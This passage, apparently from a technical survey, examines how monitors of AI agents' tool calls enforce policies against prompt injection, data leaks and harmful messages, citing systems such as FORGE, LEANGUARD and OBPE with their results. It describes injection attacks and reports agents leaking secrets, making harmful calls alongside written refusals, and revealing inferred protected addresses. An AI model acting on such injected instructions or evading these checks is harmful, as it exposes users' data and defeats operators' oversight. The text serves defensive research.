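The experiments used τ-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks (115 retail and 50 airline). Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial cases to each group, in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal. Conformance is the percentage of cases in which the agent followed the policies. Each cell below gives conformance without Agent-C and then with it.

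| Model and domain | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Conformance, adversarial cases | Harm, adversarial cases | Ordinary tasks completed within policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100 | 23.5 → 100 | 29.4 → 0 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 47.1 → 100 | 11.8 → 0 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 → 100 | 70.6 → 100 | 3.9 → 0 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
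| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 78.4 → 100 | 2.0 → 0 | 38.0 → 42.8 |

These figures cover all the policies, not just the refund rule. Agent-C refuses every call that would break its rules, so a correct implementation should achieve full conformance. Zero harm then follows by definition, because the paper counts a case as harmful only if the agent both broke the policy and completed the forbidden task. The last column is a better test of the system's value. Enforcement slightly increased the number of completed tasks. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, gained much more, rising from 25.5% to 53.3% of the retail tasks.

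A perfect score doesn't prove that the rules match the written policy. The policy requires an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the formal condition accepts any payment value that contains "gift_card". A refund to someone else's gift card would go through unless the refund tool or another rule blocked it.

Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the database. If an employee edits the order after Agent-C checks the refund call but before the refund happens, the check will have used an outdated record.

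### Tracing what influenced a call

Whether an outside address is an acceptable destination can depend on what went into the email. FORGE, the system by Palumbo and colleagues, therefore blocks outgoing messages that untrusted input and sensitive data may both have influenced. It traces influence through a graph in which each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an arrow leads from an event to any later event that may depend on it. The rules pass two labels along these arrows:

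- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event has a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that has a secret.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document, and the document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outsider. The agent reads the document, then reads a sensitive file, and proposes an email to an outside address. The email depends on both the document and the file, so it receives the labels of both, and FORGE blocks it.

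A language model can draw on anything in its input, so FORGE links each new message from the model to every message in the history it received. Once that history includes both the vendor's document and the sensitive file, the rule blocks any email to an outsider, even one that uses neither. In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent given only a written warning leaked top-secret plans in all five trials. With the rule in force, it leaked nothing and still completed the harmless task of sending an internal email in all five.

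FORGE can also judge arguments one by one. This helps when the agent has read hostile text but took the value in question from the user. Palumbo and colleagues call a value anchored if it comes from the user's request, from records that the operator maintains or from another trusted source. Their policy for AgentDojo contains these rules, among others:

- Every destination of a tainted outgoing action must be anchored. FORGE also denies the call if the agent leaves the destination field empty, because "every destination is anchored" is trivially true when there are no destinations.
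- The user must have asked for this type of effect, such as a deletion or a cancellation.
- For most effects, the specific target must come from the user or the operator's records, or fit a criterion that the user gave.

The rule about targets is needed when a user asks the agent to delete the largest file. The request contains no file identifier, and checking an identifier's origin can't show whether it belongs to the right file, because all the identifiers come from the same folder listing. FORGE therefore works out from the listing which file is largest and denies any call to delete a different one.

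An experiment on AgentDojo compared these rules with a policy that blocks every consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted text. It used GPT-4o and five rounds of 97 harmless and 949 attacked runs. In all the runs below, the software repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Attacks that took effect | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
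| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| One label for the whole context | 0.3% | 33.2% |
| Rules for individual arguments | 0.2% | 62.5% |

The two policies stopped attacks about equally well, but the rules for individual arguments preserved nearly twice as much useful work. Even with those rules, useful work was about 21 percentage points lower than with no policy.

A value from a trusted source can also be wrong. In a few attacked runs without the repeated request, the user asked for the highest-rated hotel under a price ceiling, while the attacker wanted the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. FORGE allowed the attacker's booking because the hotel's name came from a trusted catalogue, the dates matched, and the policy had no rule about price or rating.

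*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents PACT, another system that tracks the provenance of each argument, and reports similar limits. PACT does not address dangerous calls whose values all come from trusted sources, or harmful text in free-text arguments. It also relies on a contract for each tool that specifies how much authority each argument carries. If the contract treats a payee as ordinary content, PACT will not protect that argument.

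### When the argument is a program

A monitor can check an account number against a list, but the argument of `run_shell` is a program, and so is a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. An agent allowed to use such a tool can do anything that programs passed to it can do, unless something else restricts them.

The simplest check searches the arguments' text for suspicious patterns. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) extracts all the text from a call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns. One example in the paper is a query that reads a table of users and then deletes an audit log. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own collection and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries that joined search conditions with "or", which attackers also do. The 48 attacks used known techniques, and Yuan and colleagues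 acknowledge that the system may miss new variants. Pattern matching is weak here because the same deletion can be written in many ways, and a program can assemble the command while it runs.

*CARE* (2026) converts each shell command to a standard form, then collects evidence about its syntax, meaning, file paths and known risks. It uses a language model only if this evidence is inconclusive, so most verdicts are fast and reproducible. However, it evaluates only one command at a time.

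### What no general checker can decide

Better analysis lets a monitor judge more programs correctly, but no analysis can handle all of them. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any script will ever delete `budget.xlsx`. For any program Q, we could write a script that first simulates Q without access to any files and then deletes `budget.xlsx`. This script deletes the file if and only if Q eventually stops, so the checker could determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the checker can't exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) credits Alfonseca and colleagues with this link between stopping and a harmful action.

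Rice's theorem extends the result from deletions to almost every question about what programs do. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) states a version for programs that perform actions. A program's behaviour is the function that maps each input to the sequence of actions the program performs. A policy is behavioural if it gives the same verdict on any two programs with the same behaviour. By the theorem, if some programs satisfy a behavioural policy and others violate it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it satisfies the policy. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example "This agent stays within its refund limit".

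A monitor may have a script's complete text and all its input, which together determine what the script will do, and still have no general method for working that out. This differs from a blind spot, where the monitor lacks a fact, such as the state of the backup when the trace omits it.

The theorem doesn't rule out useful checkers. *Intent-Driven Computing* explains that no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound (never approving a bad program), complete (approving every good one) and decidable (always finishing with an answer) at once. A monitor can give up completeness and block every script that it can't prove safe. It will then block some harmless scripts, but it can still approve many simple ones, such as one that only lists the files in a folder.

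Another option is to watch the script while it runs. A monitor inside the operating system can stop a deletion when the script attempts it, so it doesn't have to predict the deletion. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* cites a result by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider that analysis before execution can enforce only policies that an algorithm can decide, while execution monitors can at most enforce policies whose violations a computer can detect in finite time. A tool-call monitor that has only the command must decide before the script starts, so it has to predict what the script will do.

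Operators can also avoid the problem by restricting what the agent may write. They can replace `run_shell` with a tool `delete_file(path)`, so that the monitor only has to work out which file the path refers to and compare it with a list. For databases, they can offer a small query language that can read named tables but not change them. FORGE's own rules use Datalog, a restricted language in which evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts. An agent limited to such a language can't do jobs that the language can't express.

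A sandbox lets any script run but restricts its effects by limiting what it can access. If `budget.xlsx` is read-only in the sandbox, no script can delete it, so every program satisfies the policy "never delete `budget.xlsx`". Rice's theorem concerns only policies that some programs satisfy and others violate, so it no longer applies, and the monitor doesn't need to analyse the script. But the operator must know in advance what to protect, and making the whole shared folder read-only would also stop the clean-up that the user requested. Palumbo and colleagues object that sandboxes are often too coarse and disable legitimate work.

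## Harmful text inside permitted calls

Making `budget.xlsx` read-only works because the harm is a change to one file. No similar restriction is available when the harm is in the text of a message. Suppose a medical clinic uses the assistant to answer patients' emails. A patient with a penicillin allergy on file asks whether it is safe to take leftover amoxicillin. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the answer is no, but the assistant calls `send_email` with the text "Yes, you can take it". The call passes checks on the tool, the recipient and the request, because the clinic permits email to patients, the address comes from its own records, and the patient asked for an answer.

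Let F(r) be the observation O(r) with all free text removed. It keeps the tool names and their order, recipients, amounts, identifiers and times. A harmful run r and a harmless run s form a content blind spot if F(r) = F(s) and the harm in r comes from what its text means. Here s is the run in which the assistant writes "No, don't take it". By the pair argument, every monitor that reads only structured fields misjudges at least one of the two emails.

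The text is in the trace, so a monitor that reads it can do better. But the monitor also needs the patient's file and the knowledge that amoxicillin is a penicillin. If nobody has recorded the allergy, the monitor can't tell from the text whether "Yes, you can take it" is correct or dangerous for a particular patient.

A monitor can compare an account number with a list of known payees, but there is no list of acceptable sentences, because the same advice can be worded in countless ways and a single "not" reverses it. A dose written in an email, such as "Take 50 mg", is also free text, but the clinic could offer a tool `send_dose(patient, drug, milligrams)` that fills in a fixed template. The monitor could then compare the number with the prescription, as it compares a payment with an invoice. A template can't answer a patient's own question, so a clinic that wants the assistant to answer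 questions has to let it write free text.

### What structural rules catch

R-Judge is a public collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues replayed all 571 records through five general rules, which flag a record if the agent deletes something, disables a protection, makes a payment, exports data or changes a device without prior approval. The rules flagged 71 of the 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of the 270 safe ones (16.3%). The gap is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 14. About 53% of all the records are unsafe, and the share is only 62% among the flagged ones.

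Kekatos and colleagues explain that most of the unsafe records involve privacy leaks, misinformation or unsafe advice, which don't show in the structure of the trace. An agent makes the same calls whether its advice is good or bad. There were also few approvals for the rules to detect, since only 2 of the 571 records contain an explicit one. The rules mostly detected risky kinds of call, which safe records also contain.

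Some of the 230 misses have other causes. In one record, the agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. The general rules missed this, but a rule that requires consent for permanent access caught it. The 76.4% miss rate therefore overstates how much harm structural rules cannot catch.

A monitor can also flag an attack without detecting what makes it harmful. In about 29% of the STAC attack chains, the harm lies in text or in how the agent trusts or filters tool results. The general rules flagged about 69% of these chains, a figure implied by their rates of 71.8% on all chains and 72.8% on the rest. But they flagged the act of sending, so they would have flagged a correct email too.

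Checking an agent's design in advance has the same limit. *Agentproof* (2026) verifies the graph of steps an agent may follow, but states that this proves nothing about whether the model's outputs are factual.

### Attacks that need only a reply

LEANGUARD, by Sankar and colleagues, checks each proposed tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They tested it on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Some of DTap's customer-service and travel attacks need no tool call, because they succeed as soon as the agent writes the wrong reply, such as a request for the customer's passport details under a false pretext. These attacks succeeded in 41.0% of 459 episodes without LEANGUARD and in 30.2% of 430 episodes with it. Across all direct attacks, where the hostile instruction comes in the user's own message, the success rate fell much further, from 57.9% to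 5.9%.

The 11-point fall is surprising, since LEANGUARD never reads the reply. Blocked calls may have changed what the model wrote next. Missing scores may also explain part of the fall. Across the two domains, 382 guarded and 230 unguarded episodes have no score, mostly because the conversation had grown too long.

The medical tasks show the same split between calls and text. The table gives success rates for direct attacks.

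| Medical attack | Needs a tool call | Without LEANGUARD | With LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated diagnosis | No | 53.0% | 25.5% |
| Ignored allergy | No | 57.5% | 26.4% |
| Needlessly expensive drug | No | 61.7% | 37.0% |
| High-cost billing | No | 61.3% | 27.9% |
| Billing for a costlier service ("upcoding") | No | 43.7% | 21.4% |
| Excessive tests | Yes | 52.9% for costly tests, 41.4% for others | 0.0% |
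| Collecting unnecessary personal data | Yes | 60.5% | 0.0% |

The attacks that needed a call stopped completely, while the others still succeeded a fifth to a third of the time, or slightly more. In these runs LEANGUARD also refused to register patients, so most later calls failed and the agents could do little of their normal work. The falls in the first five rows are therefore not evidence that LEANGUARD recognises bad advice.

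Across all the DTap domains tested, 289 attacks succeeded despite LEANGUARD. It had allowed no calls in 158 of them and only calls that read data in the other 131. The harm reached the user through the reply, which in many agents is not a tool call, so a call monitor cannot block it. The host can make replies blockable by treating each one as a call to a tool such as `send_reply(text)`, but the monitor still has to detect whether the text is harmful.

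LEANGUARD's policy for DTap can require an independent review of the exact text before the agent publishes it. Sankar and colleagues point out that such a review shows that a second party approved the text, but not that it is correct. No such reviews were granted in the tests.

### A classifier that supplies a predicate

The main remedy is to let another program read the text and report a predicate to the monitor. This program may be a classifier, which has learned from examples to sort texts into categories, or a general language model with written instructions. The clinic could use the rule

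always, for every m: email(m) and medical_advice(m) → once clinician_approved(m)

Before the agent sends an email m, the classifier checks whether it contains medical advice. If it does, the monitor searches the trace for a clinician's approval of that exact text. The classifier only has to recognise medical advice, and a clinician judges whether the advice is right. A more ambitious predicate, contradicts_record(m), would have a language model compare the email with the patient's file. This would save the clinician's time but rely on the model being right about drugs.

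Some evidence supports this division of labour. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that language models label individual propositions very accurately but are limited in how they judge constraints over time, which a temporal rule checks instead.

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. SpecGuard translates the messages into 15 propositions, such as whether the user has set a harmful objective, whether the assistant has given procedural detail and whether a reply effectively refuses. Ten rules describe forbidden patterns within a turn or across two adjacent turns. For example, a rule could catch a harmful objective in one turn followed by substantive help in the next. SpecGuard holds each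 reply and releases it only if no rule matches. Each alarm lists the rule, the turns and the evidence, so a person can check it.

Whether the logic adds anything depends largely on the choice of propositions. A rule based on the proposition "this reply is harmful" just repeats the classifier's verdict, while a rule based on surface features such as particular words misses paraphrases. Li and colleagues therefore choose propositions between these extremes, using facts that someone can verify against a specific message. Every rule also requires evidence from the assistant's side, so a suspicious request alone doesn't trigger an alert.

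SpecGuard suits jailbreaks better than the clinic's problem. The patient's question is innocent, and checking whether a user has a harmful objective doesn't show whether the answer is true. The same applies to TemporalGuard, a system by Cohen and colleagues that, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), enforces past-time rules on conversations. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) comes closer to checking the content. Its verifier records which premises support each claim in a conversation and tests whether a proposed statement has adequate support. It could catch "you can take it" if that answer relied on "no known allergies" and a later message had overturned this premise. It would still miss a false premise that nobody had challenged.

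Google Cloud offers a version without formal rules, called semantic governance policies. An administrator writes constraints in plain English, and a language model applies them to each proposed tool call. The model receives the user's prompt, the constraints, the list of tools, the chat history and the proposed call. By default, it also checks whether the call matches what the user asked for. It returns "allow" or "deny", with a reason for each denial.

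One of Google Cloud's examples is a ban on automated refunds above $75, which an ordinary numerical rule can enforce more reliably than a language model. A language model is more useful for a constraint like "send no email that contradicts the patient's record", but it can't catch an email that contradicts a recorded allergy unless the allergy appears in its inputs. Hostile text in the chat history can also mislead the model.

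Google Cloud's policy engine judges tool calls, and a separate product, Model Armor, scans prompts and responses. The overview describes response scanning as masking personal and health information. The policy engine would therefore check the meaning of wrong advice about amoxicillin if the assistant emailed it through a tool, but the same advice in a chat reply would perhaps get only a privacy scan.

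### How often the judges are wrong

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had GPT-4o judge whether agents' replies were harmful. It agreed with a human annotator on 86% of 400 replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.738 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Judges based on Claude and Gemini had kappas of 0.772 and 0.700. Disagreement on about one reply in seven is a lot for a component that is supposed to block calls, although the human may have been wrong in some cases. The agreement rate also doesn't show how many disagreements were misses and how many were false alarms.

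*Lean4Agent* (2026) reports a much lower error rate on an easier task. A language model wrote 1,460 predicates to describe the steps of 12 planned workflows, and a manual check found 36 of them wrong (2.47%). Of these, 34 were too permissive. Correcting all 36 changed none of the verification results. But the model faced no attacker and described planned steps, whereas a live monitor has to judge whatever the agent writes.

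Some errors come from missing facts, and a monitor that understood text better would still make them. Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge review calls that LEANGUARD had allowed on customer-service tasks, and the judge flagged 182 of them. In 37 of those cases, LEANGUARD had used facts that the judge didn't have, such as a record that the customer's phone was abroad.

Even a good classifier causes trouble when a task requires many checks. An independent 1% risk per call already gave an 18% chance of an interruption over 20 harmless calls. Over 50 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

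1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

To bring this down to 5%, the operator would need a classifier with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per check.

Independence is a strong assumption because the texts in one task usually resemble each other, so the same 1% rate per check can lead to very different results.

| How false alarms relate | Tasks with at least one false alarm | Average false alarms per task |
|---|---|---|
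| They always occur together | 1% | 0.5 |
| They are independent | 39.5% | 0.5 |
| They never occur together | 50% | 0.5 |

Correlated false alarms are concentrated in fewer tasks. If they always occur together, 99 tasks in 100 run without interruption and the remaining one triggers an alarm at every step. At the clinic, this might happen in every conversation about a particular drug. The average false alarm rate would still look acceptable, but those patients would never get an automatic answer, even if the agent reworded the email.

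A second filter helps less when it tends to miss the same harmful texts as the first. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful texts and their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful texts get past both. If they miss the same texts, 10% get past both, and the second filter adds nothing. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file. If the tool fails with probability p, assuming independence gives a combined failure probability of p². But a tool that overlooks a name the first time will probably overlook it again, so the real risk can remain p.

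### Rules over uncertain facts

Classifiers usually return a probability, so a yes-or-no rule needs a threshold to convert it to true or false. Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how this loses information. Their example rule blocks a call to an outside service if any message the call draws on mentions a certain company's confidential business. For two such messages, a classifier puts the probability of a mention at 0.45 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor treats both mentions as false and allows the call. But if the two mentions are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. Depending on how they are correlated, it can be anywhere from 45% to 70%.

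Their system keeps the probabilities and calculates the highest risk that any correlation between the facts would allow. For two facts A and B, the relevant limits are

P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B),
P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

In the paper's worked example, an agent redacts `a.txt`, merges the result with `b.txt` and sends the merged file to an outsider. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data leaks if `a.txt` is sensitive and redaction fails, or if `b.txt` is sensitive.

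| Event | If all facts are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| `a.txt` is sensitive and redaction fails | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Sensitive data leaks | 0.09 + 0.20 − 0.018 = 0.272 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 |

An operator who blocks at a risk of 30% would allow this email under the first calculation and block it under the second.

Computing the exact worst case means checking every combination of true and false facts, and each new fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve an easier optimisation problem that involves only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the exact worst case, so if the calculated risk is under the operator's limit, the true risk is too, provided the input probabilities are correct.

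The operator gets those inputs by testing each tool on labelled examples and taking an upper confidence bound on its failure rate. For example, a filter that makes no errors in 300 trials has a 95% upper bound of about 1%.

On a set of recorded shell-command tasks with a risk limit of 50%, the system blocked every trace whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit, and no others. A monitor with thresholds and a simulation that assumed independence each caught 70.2% of those traces. However, the researchers generated the classifier probabilities at random and counted a trace as unsafe based on its calculated risk. They also left out traces with more than 12 input facts and rules in total. The experiment therefore shows that the approximation is accurate on short traces, but it doesn't measure how well any classifier reads text.

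On long runs, the worst-case bound can reach 100%, which makes it useless. For example, if each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of a leak, the limits above allow a total risk of 100%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call this their main limitation. Information about correlations can tighten the bound, but someone has to supply correct information.

They also assume that attackers can't change the error rates, either because the classifier reads only trusted text or because its training has made it robust. This is plausible for a company's own documents but much less so for an email that a hostile message has shaped, since an attacker can try different wordings until one gets past the classifier. A 1% miss rate on ordinary emails is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier will miss emails written to evade it.

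A formal guarantee still holds when a classifier is added, but it covers less. For the clinic, it ensures that a clinician approves every email the classifier labels as medical advice before it is sent. Medical advice that the classifier misses is sent without approval. The operator can add a numerical bound on how often this happens, but only for emails like those in the classifier's test set.

### Whether a tool monitor should judge text at all

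One could reasonably object that model training or output filters should handle harmful content. A model that knows amoxicillin is a penicillin gives the right answer in an email, a chat or a document without a separate rule for each. A filter on all the model's output also covers replies that involve no tool. Nawal and colleagues gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool to fetch the page. One of the models, Mistral-7B, called the tool for only 7.8% of the requests, but 64.5% of its answers without a call were harmful. A monitor that read only tool calls would have missed most of the harm from this model.

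But training a model to refuse in words doesn't reliably stop it from acting. In the same study, 33.6% of harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. A filter that read only the model's message would have missed those calls. Nawal and colleagues then trained each model on written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, and the models still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls. In the other four, the training also damaged harmless tool use. The models were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the tool could only fetch pages, so the rates may be quite different for a stronger agent that sends email.

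A filter on the final reply runs after `send_email` has delivered its text, too late to withdraw the advice. A filter that sees only the sentence "Yes, you can take it" also has no basis for blocking it, because the sentence is true for most patients. The monitor intercepts the call before it runs and can fetch the patient's file, so it is well placed to decide when a text needs checking and what to compare it with. A medical classifier or a clinician can then judge the text. The clinic should check chat replies the same way, since the advice is just as dangerous there.

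## Harm assembled from permitted steps

Some harms arise only from several actions combined, so checking each email or payment on its own will miss them. Suppose the operator lets the office assistant pay up to 1,000 at a time but wants no more than 1,000 to leave the account in a day. If the assistant makes four payments of 300 in one day, each is permitted, but together they come to 1,200.

C(r) is the call the agent has just proposed in run r, including its argument values but not the earlier trace. A harmful run r and a harmless run s form a combination blind spot if C(r) = C(s) and the harm in r depends on what happened before that call. For example, r might end with the fourth payment of 300 that day, and s with an identical payment that is the first of the day. Every monitor that reads only the current call gives both runs the same verdict, so it misjudges one of them.

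A monitor that keeps a history can do better, but what it needs to record depends on how the steps combine. The phrase "split goal" covers four different problems.

| How the steps combine | Office example | Can a temporal rule express it? | What the monitor must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden order | Reading the payroll, then emailing an outsider | Yes, with "once" | Whether the read has happened |
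| Cumulative total | Four payments of 300 in a day | Yes, if the rule language can add | The time and amount of each recent payment |
| Information that is sensitive only in combination | Names by staff number, then salaries by staff number | Yes for combinations that someone has listed | What each person has already received |
| A purpose that no listed pattern describes | Steps towards a fraud that nobody has thought of | No | Potentially the whole history |

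A rule that forbids steps in a certain order takes the least memory to check. For the payroll rule, the monitor stores only one bit, however long the trace is. The bit changes from 0 to 1 when the agent reads the payroll and never changes back.

### Order rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested order rules on multi-step attacks. They used the same five general rules as on R-Judge, each requiring approval before one class of risky action.

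| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains, at the harmful last step | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

The detection rates look respectable for rules about history, but history contributed almost nothing to them. Each rule has the form

risky(a) → once approved(a).

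The rules take earlier events into account only through the condition "once approved", and an earlier approval can remove a flag but never add one. A monitor with no memory that flagged every risky call would therefore catch at least as many attacks. The recordings also contain almost no approvals, so the rules could rarely remove a flag. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a list of keywords would have produced the same results on AgentDojo.

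The results by type of task suggest that the rules mostly detected how often a job calls for risky tools. On banking tasks, where both harmless and hostile runs move money, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. On travel tasks, which involve few payments or exports, they flagged only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. STAC has no harmless chains, so its 71.8% can't be compared with a false-alarm rate.

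The rules missed the last step of 136 chains because it fell outside the five classes. Some of these chains ended with a change to a spam filter, a calendar edit or an addition to an existing file. An operator could require approval for those actions too, but that would interrupt more ordinary work.

The timing of the first flag also matters, because an early flag could stop an attack before it gets far.

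| First flag | STAC chains | Successful AgentDojo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful call | 57 (11.8%) | 1,012 (52.4%) |
| At the harmful call | 297 (61.5%) | 342 (17.7%) |
| Never | 129 (26.7%) | 577 (29.9%) |

The rules flagged no calls in 129 STAC chains. In seven others, they flagged an earlier call but not the last one, so 136 chains had no flag at the last step. A live monitor could still block a call flagged at the last step, but the flag shows only that the call was of a risky type. An early flag does not prove that the monitor had detected a plan either. In AgentDojo, the agent is also working on the user's own task, so the rules may have flagged an email that the user had asked for. When a flag came early, the median lead was one call.

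Remembering earlier steps can raise a monitor's detection rate only if an earlier event makes a later call forbidden. The payroll rule works this way, as does FORGE's rule, which forbids outgoing messages when both untrusted input and sensitive data may have influenced them.

### Four payments of 300

To enforce the daily limit, the monitor adds the proposed payment to the payments of the past 24 hours. Let S be the sum of those earlier payments and a the new amount. The monitor allows the payment if

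a ≤ 1,000 and S + a ≤ 1,000.

| Time | Proposed payment | Earlier payments, S | S + a | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 300 | 0 | 300 | Allow |
| 11:00 | 300 | 300 | 600 | Allow |
| 14:00 | 300 | 600 | 900 | Allow |
| 16:00 | 300 | 900 | 1,200 | Block |

With only "once" and "since", a rule writer would have to list every combination of amounts that exceeds 1,000. Rule languages with arithmetic avoid this. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a similar rule that forbids a third change to the same device within six hours. On a hand-written log, the monitor flagged the third of three changes at hours 0, 2 and 5, but did not flag any of the changes at hours 30, 33 and 40.

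Their formula gives each change its own number, and a rule about payments needs to number each payment too. The "once" operator collects the values that have occurred into a set, which keeps no duplicates. Without the numbers, four payments of 300 to the same account would count as a single 300, and the rule would never fire.

The operator also has to choose the period that the total covers. If the total resets at midnight, the assistant can pay 900 at 23:50 and another 900 at 00:10, so 1,800 leaves the account in 20 minutes. A moving window of 24 hours prevents this, but the monitor then has to store the time of each payment as well as the total.

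Another choice is whose payments to add together. If two employees each have an assistant and the monitor keeps a separate total for each, the company's account can lose 2,000 in a day. Keeping a total for each payee leaves a similar gap, because the money can go to several accounts. To protect the company's balance, the monitor has to add up everything that leaves the company's account.

A monitor that counts only completed payments can also approve all four if they arrive together, as in the AWS example with three transfers. Millstone and colleagues therefore require the monitor to decide one at a time on calls that count toward the same total, using a reliable record of what has already happened. They designed such a control but did not test it.

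Even a correct total does not detect theft. Under a limit of 1,000 a day, a thief can take 30,000 in 30 days without breaking the rule, while an honest office with four invoices of 300 has to wait until the next day to pay the last one. The limit does cap the loss, and the operator can lower the cap by adding a monthly limit.

### Information that people must not combine

Computer scientists were studying dangerous combinations of information by 1989, when Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* gave a mathematical model of a rule for consultants who advise competing companies. The rule groups rival companies into conflict-of-interest classes and lets a consultant read the files of at most one company in each class.

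Sandhu, in *The Chinese Wall Lattice*, gives the example of two banks, A and B, and two oil companies, X and Y. A new consultant may choose any of the four. Once she has read bank A's files, she can still read about X or Y, but no longer about B. A fixed list of permissions cannot express this, because her own earlier choice determines what she may read next. A temporal rule can:

always, for every person u and companies c and d: read(u, c) and rival(c, d) → not once read(u, d)

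The monitor has to store at most one company per class for each person. It also needs a correct list of rival companies, which the trace does not contain.

Copying can get around a rule that covers only reading. Someone who has read the files of bank A and oil company X could write A's secrets into X's files, where a colleague who advises bank B could read them. The original Chinese Wall model prevents this by letting a person write to only one object, and only early on. In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) instead lets the conflicts between companies change as people write, so that new walls block the indirect route. An agent with a memory file that several users share needs the same protection, because one user's session can write what another user's session later reads.

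A University of Waterloo lecture on databases defines inference as deriving sensitive data from data that is not sensitive, and aggregation as deriving it from less sensitive data. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) note in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* that releasing a small part of a collection may be safe while releasing a large part is not. For example, an operator might let the assistant give out any employee's phone number, but not the whole directory. The monitor enforces this as another cumulative limit by counting the different records each person has received, so asking for the same number twice does not use up the allowance.

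Inference is harder to control. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* describes someone querying a database that gives out only statistics. The person knows that Baker is a female electrical engineering (EE) student, but not whether she is the only one. One query returns the number of female EE students, 1, and another returns the sum of their grade points, 2.5. Together, the two answers reveal Baker's grade.

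A minimum group size would block both queries but would not solve the problem. Suppose there are 20 EE students, of whom Baker is the only woman. Let x₁ be her grade and x₂ to x₂₀ the grades of the men. The questioner can ask for two larger totals and subtract:

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ = 59.5
x₂ + … + x₂₀ = 57.0

so x₁ = 2.5.

When queries ask for sums of grades, a monitor can detect exactly whether the answers together would reveal a single grade. It stores each answered query as a linear equation and refuses any new query that would let someone solve for one person's grade. But it can't account for facts the questioner learned elsewhere. If a group has two members and one of them asks for the total, she can subtract her own grade and learn the other's.

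### Four addresses that the agent never received

Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), the system by Millstone and colleagues, faces the same problem. It can refuse a call, hold it, or narrow a query before sending it on. It also removes forbidden records and fields and masks sensitive text before the agent receives the answer.

Adding OBPE to agents' six written rules for handling data reduced failures from 57.6% to 0.2% of trials. This comparison used 852 trials with OBPE and 852 without it, and the rest of the study's 3,621 trials tested other combinations. When the researchers weighted each group of related scenarios equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 27.7 to 54.9.

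The written rules mainly changed what the agents said. Exact disclosures in answers fell from 27.5% of trials without the rules to 3.7% with them, but the share of trials in which protected data reached the agents fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%. Adding OBPE reduced that share to zero.

Yet in the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, four answers contained an exact protected email address that the agent had never received. The agents had worked out the address from the person's name and the pattern of the organisation's addresses, which OBPE had not removed. Some gave the address while explaining why they would not disclose it. A rule against showing names alongside the address pattern would have prevented these four disclosures, but it would also have blocked much ordinary office work.

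In another trial, an agent filtered records by a hidden email field and reported how many matched: two for "@partner" and one each for "yara" and "singh". These counts revealed part of the field's contents, but the researchers' trace check recorded no failure because the field itself never reached the agent. Millstone and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving only rough counts, refusing queries about small groups, or limiting queries based on what the user has already asked.

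### Carrying suspicion from step to step

Operators cannot write a rule for a purpose they have not thought of, but they can have a language model read the history of steps and judge what they are leading to. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much the history helps. They built a dataset of about 6,200 conversations between users, agents and tools, most of them written by a language model. One part of the dataset contains harmful tasks whose individual requests look innocent.

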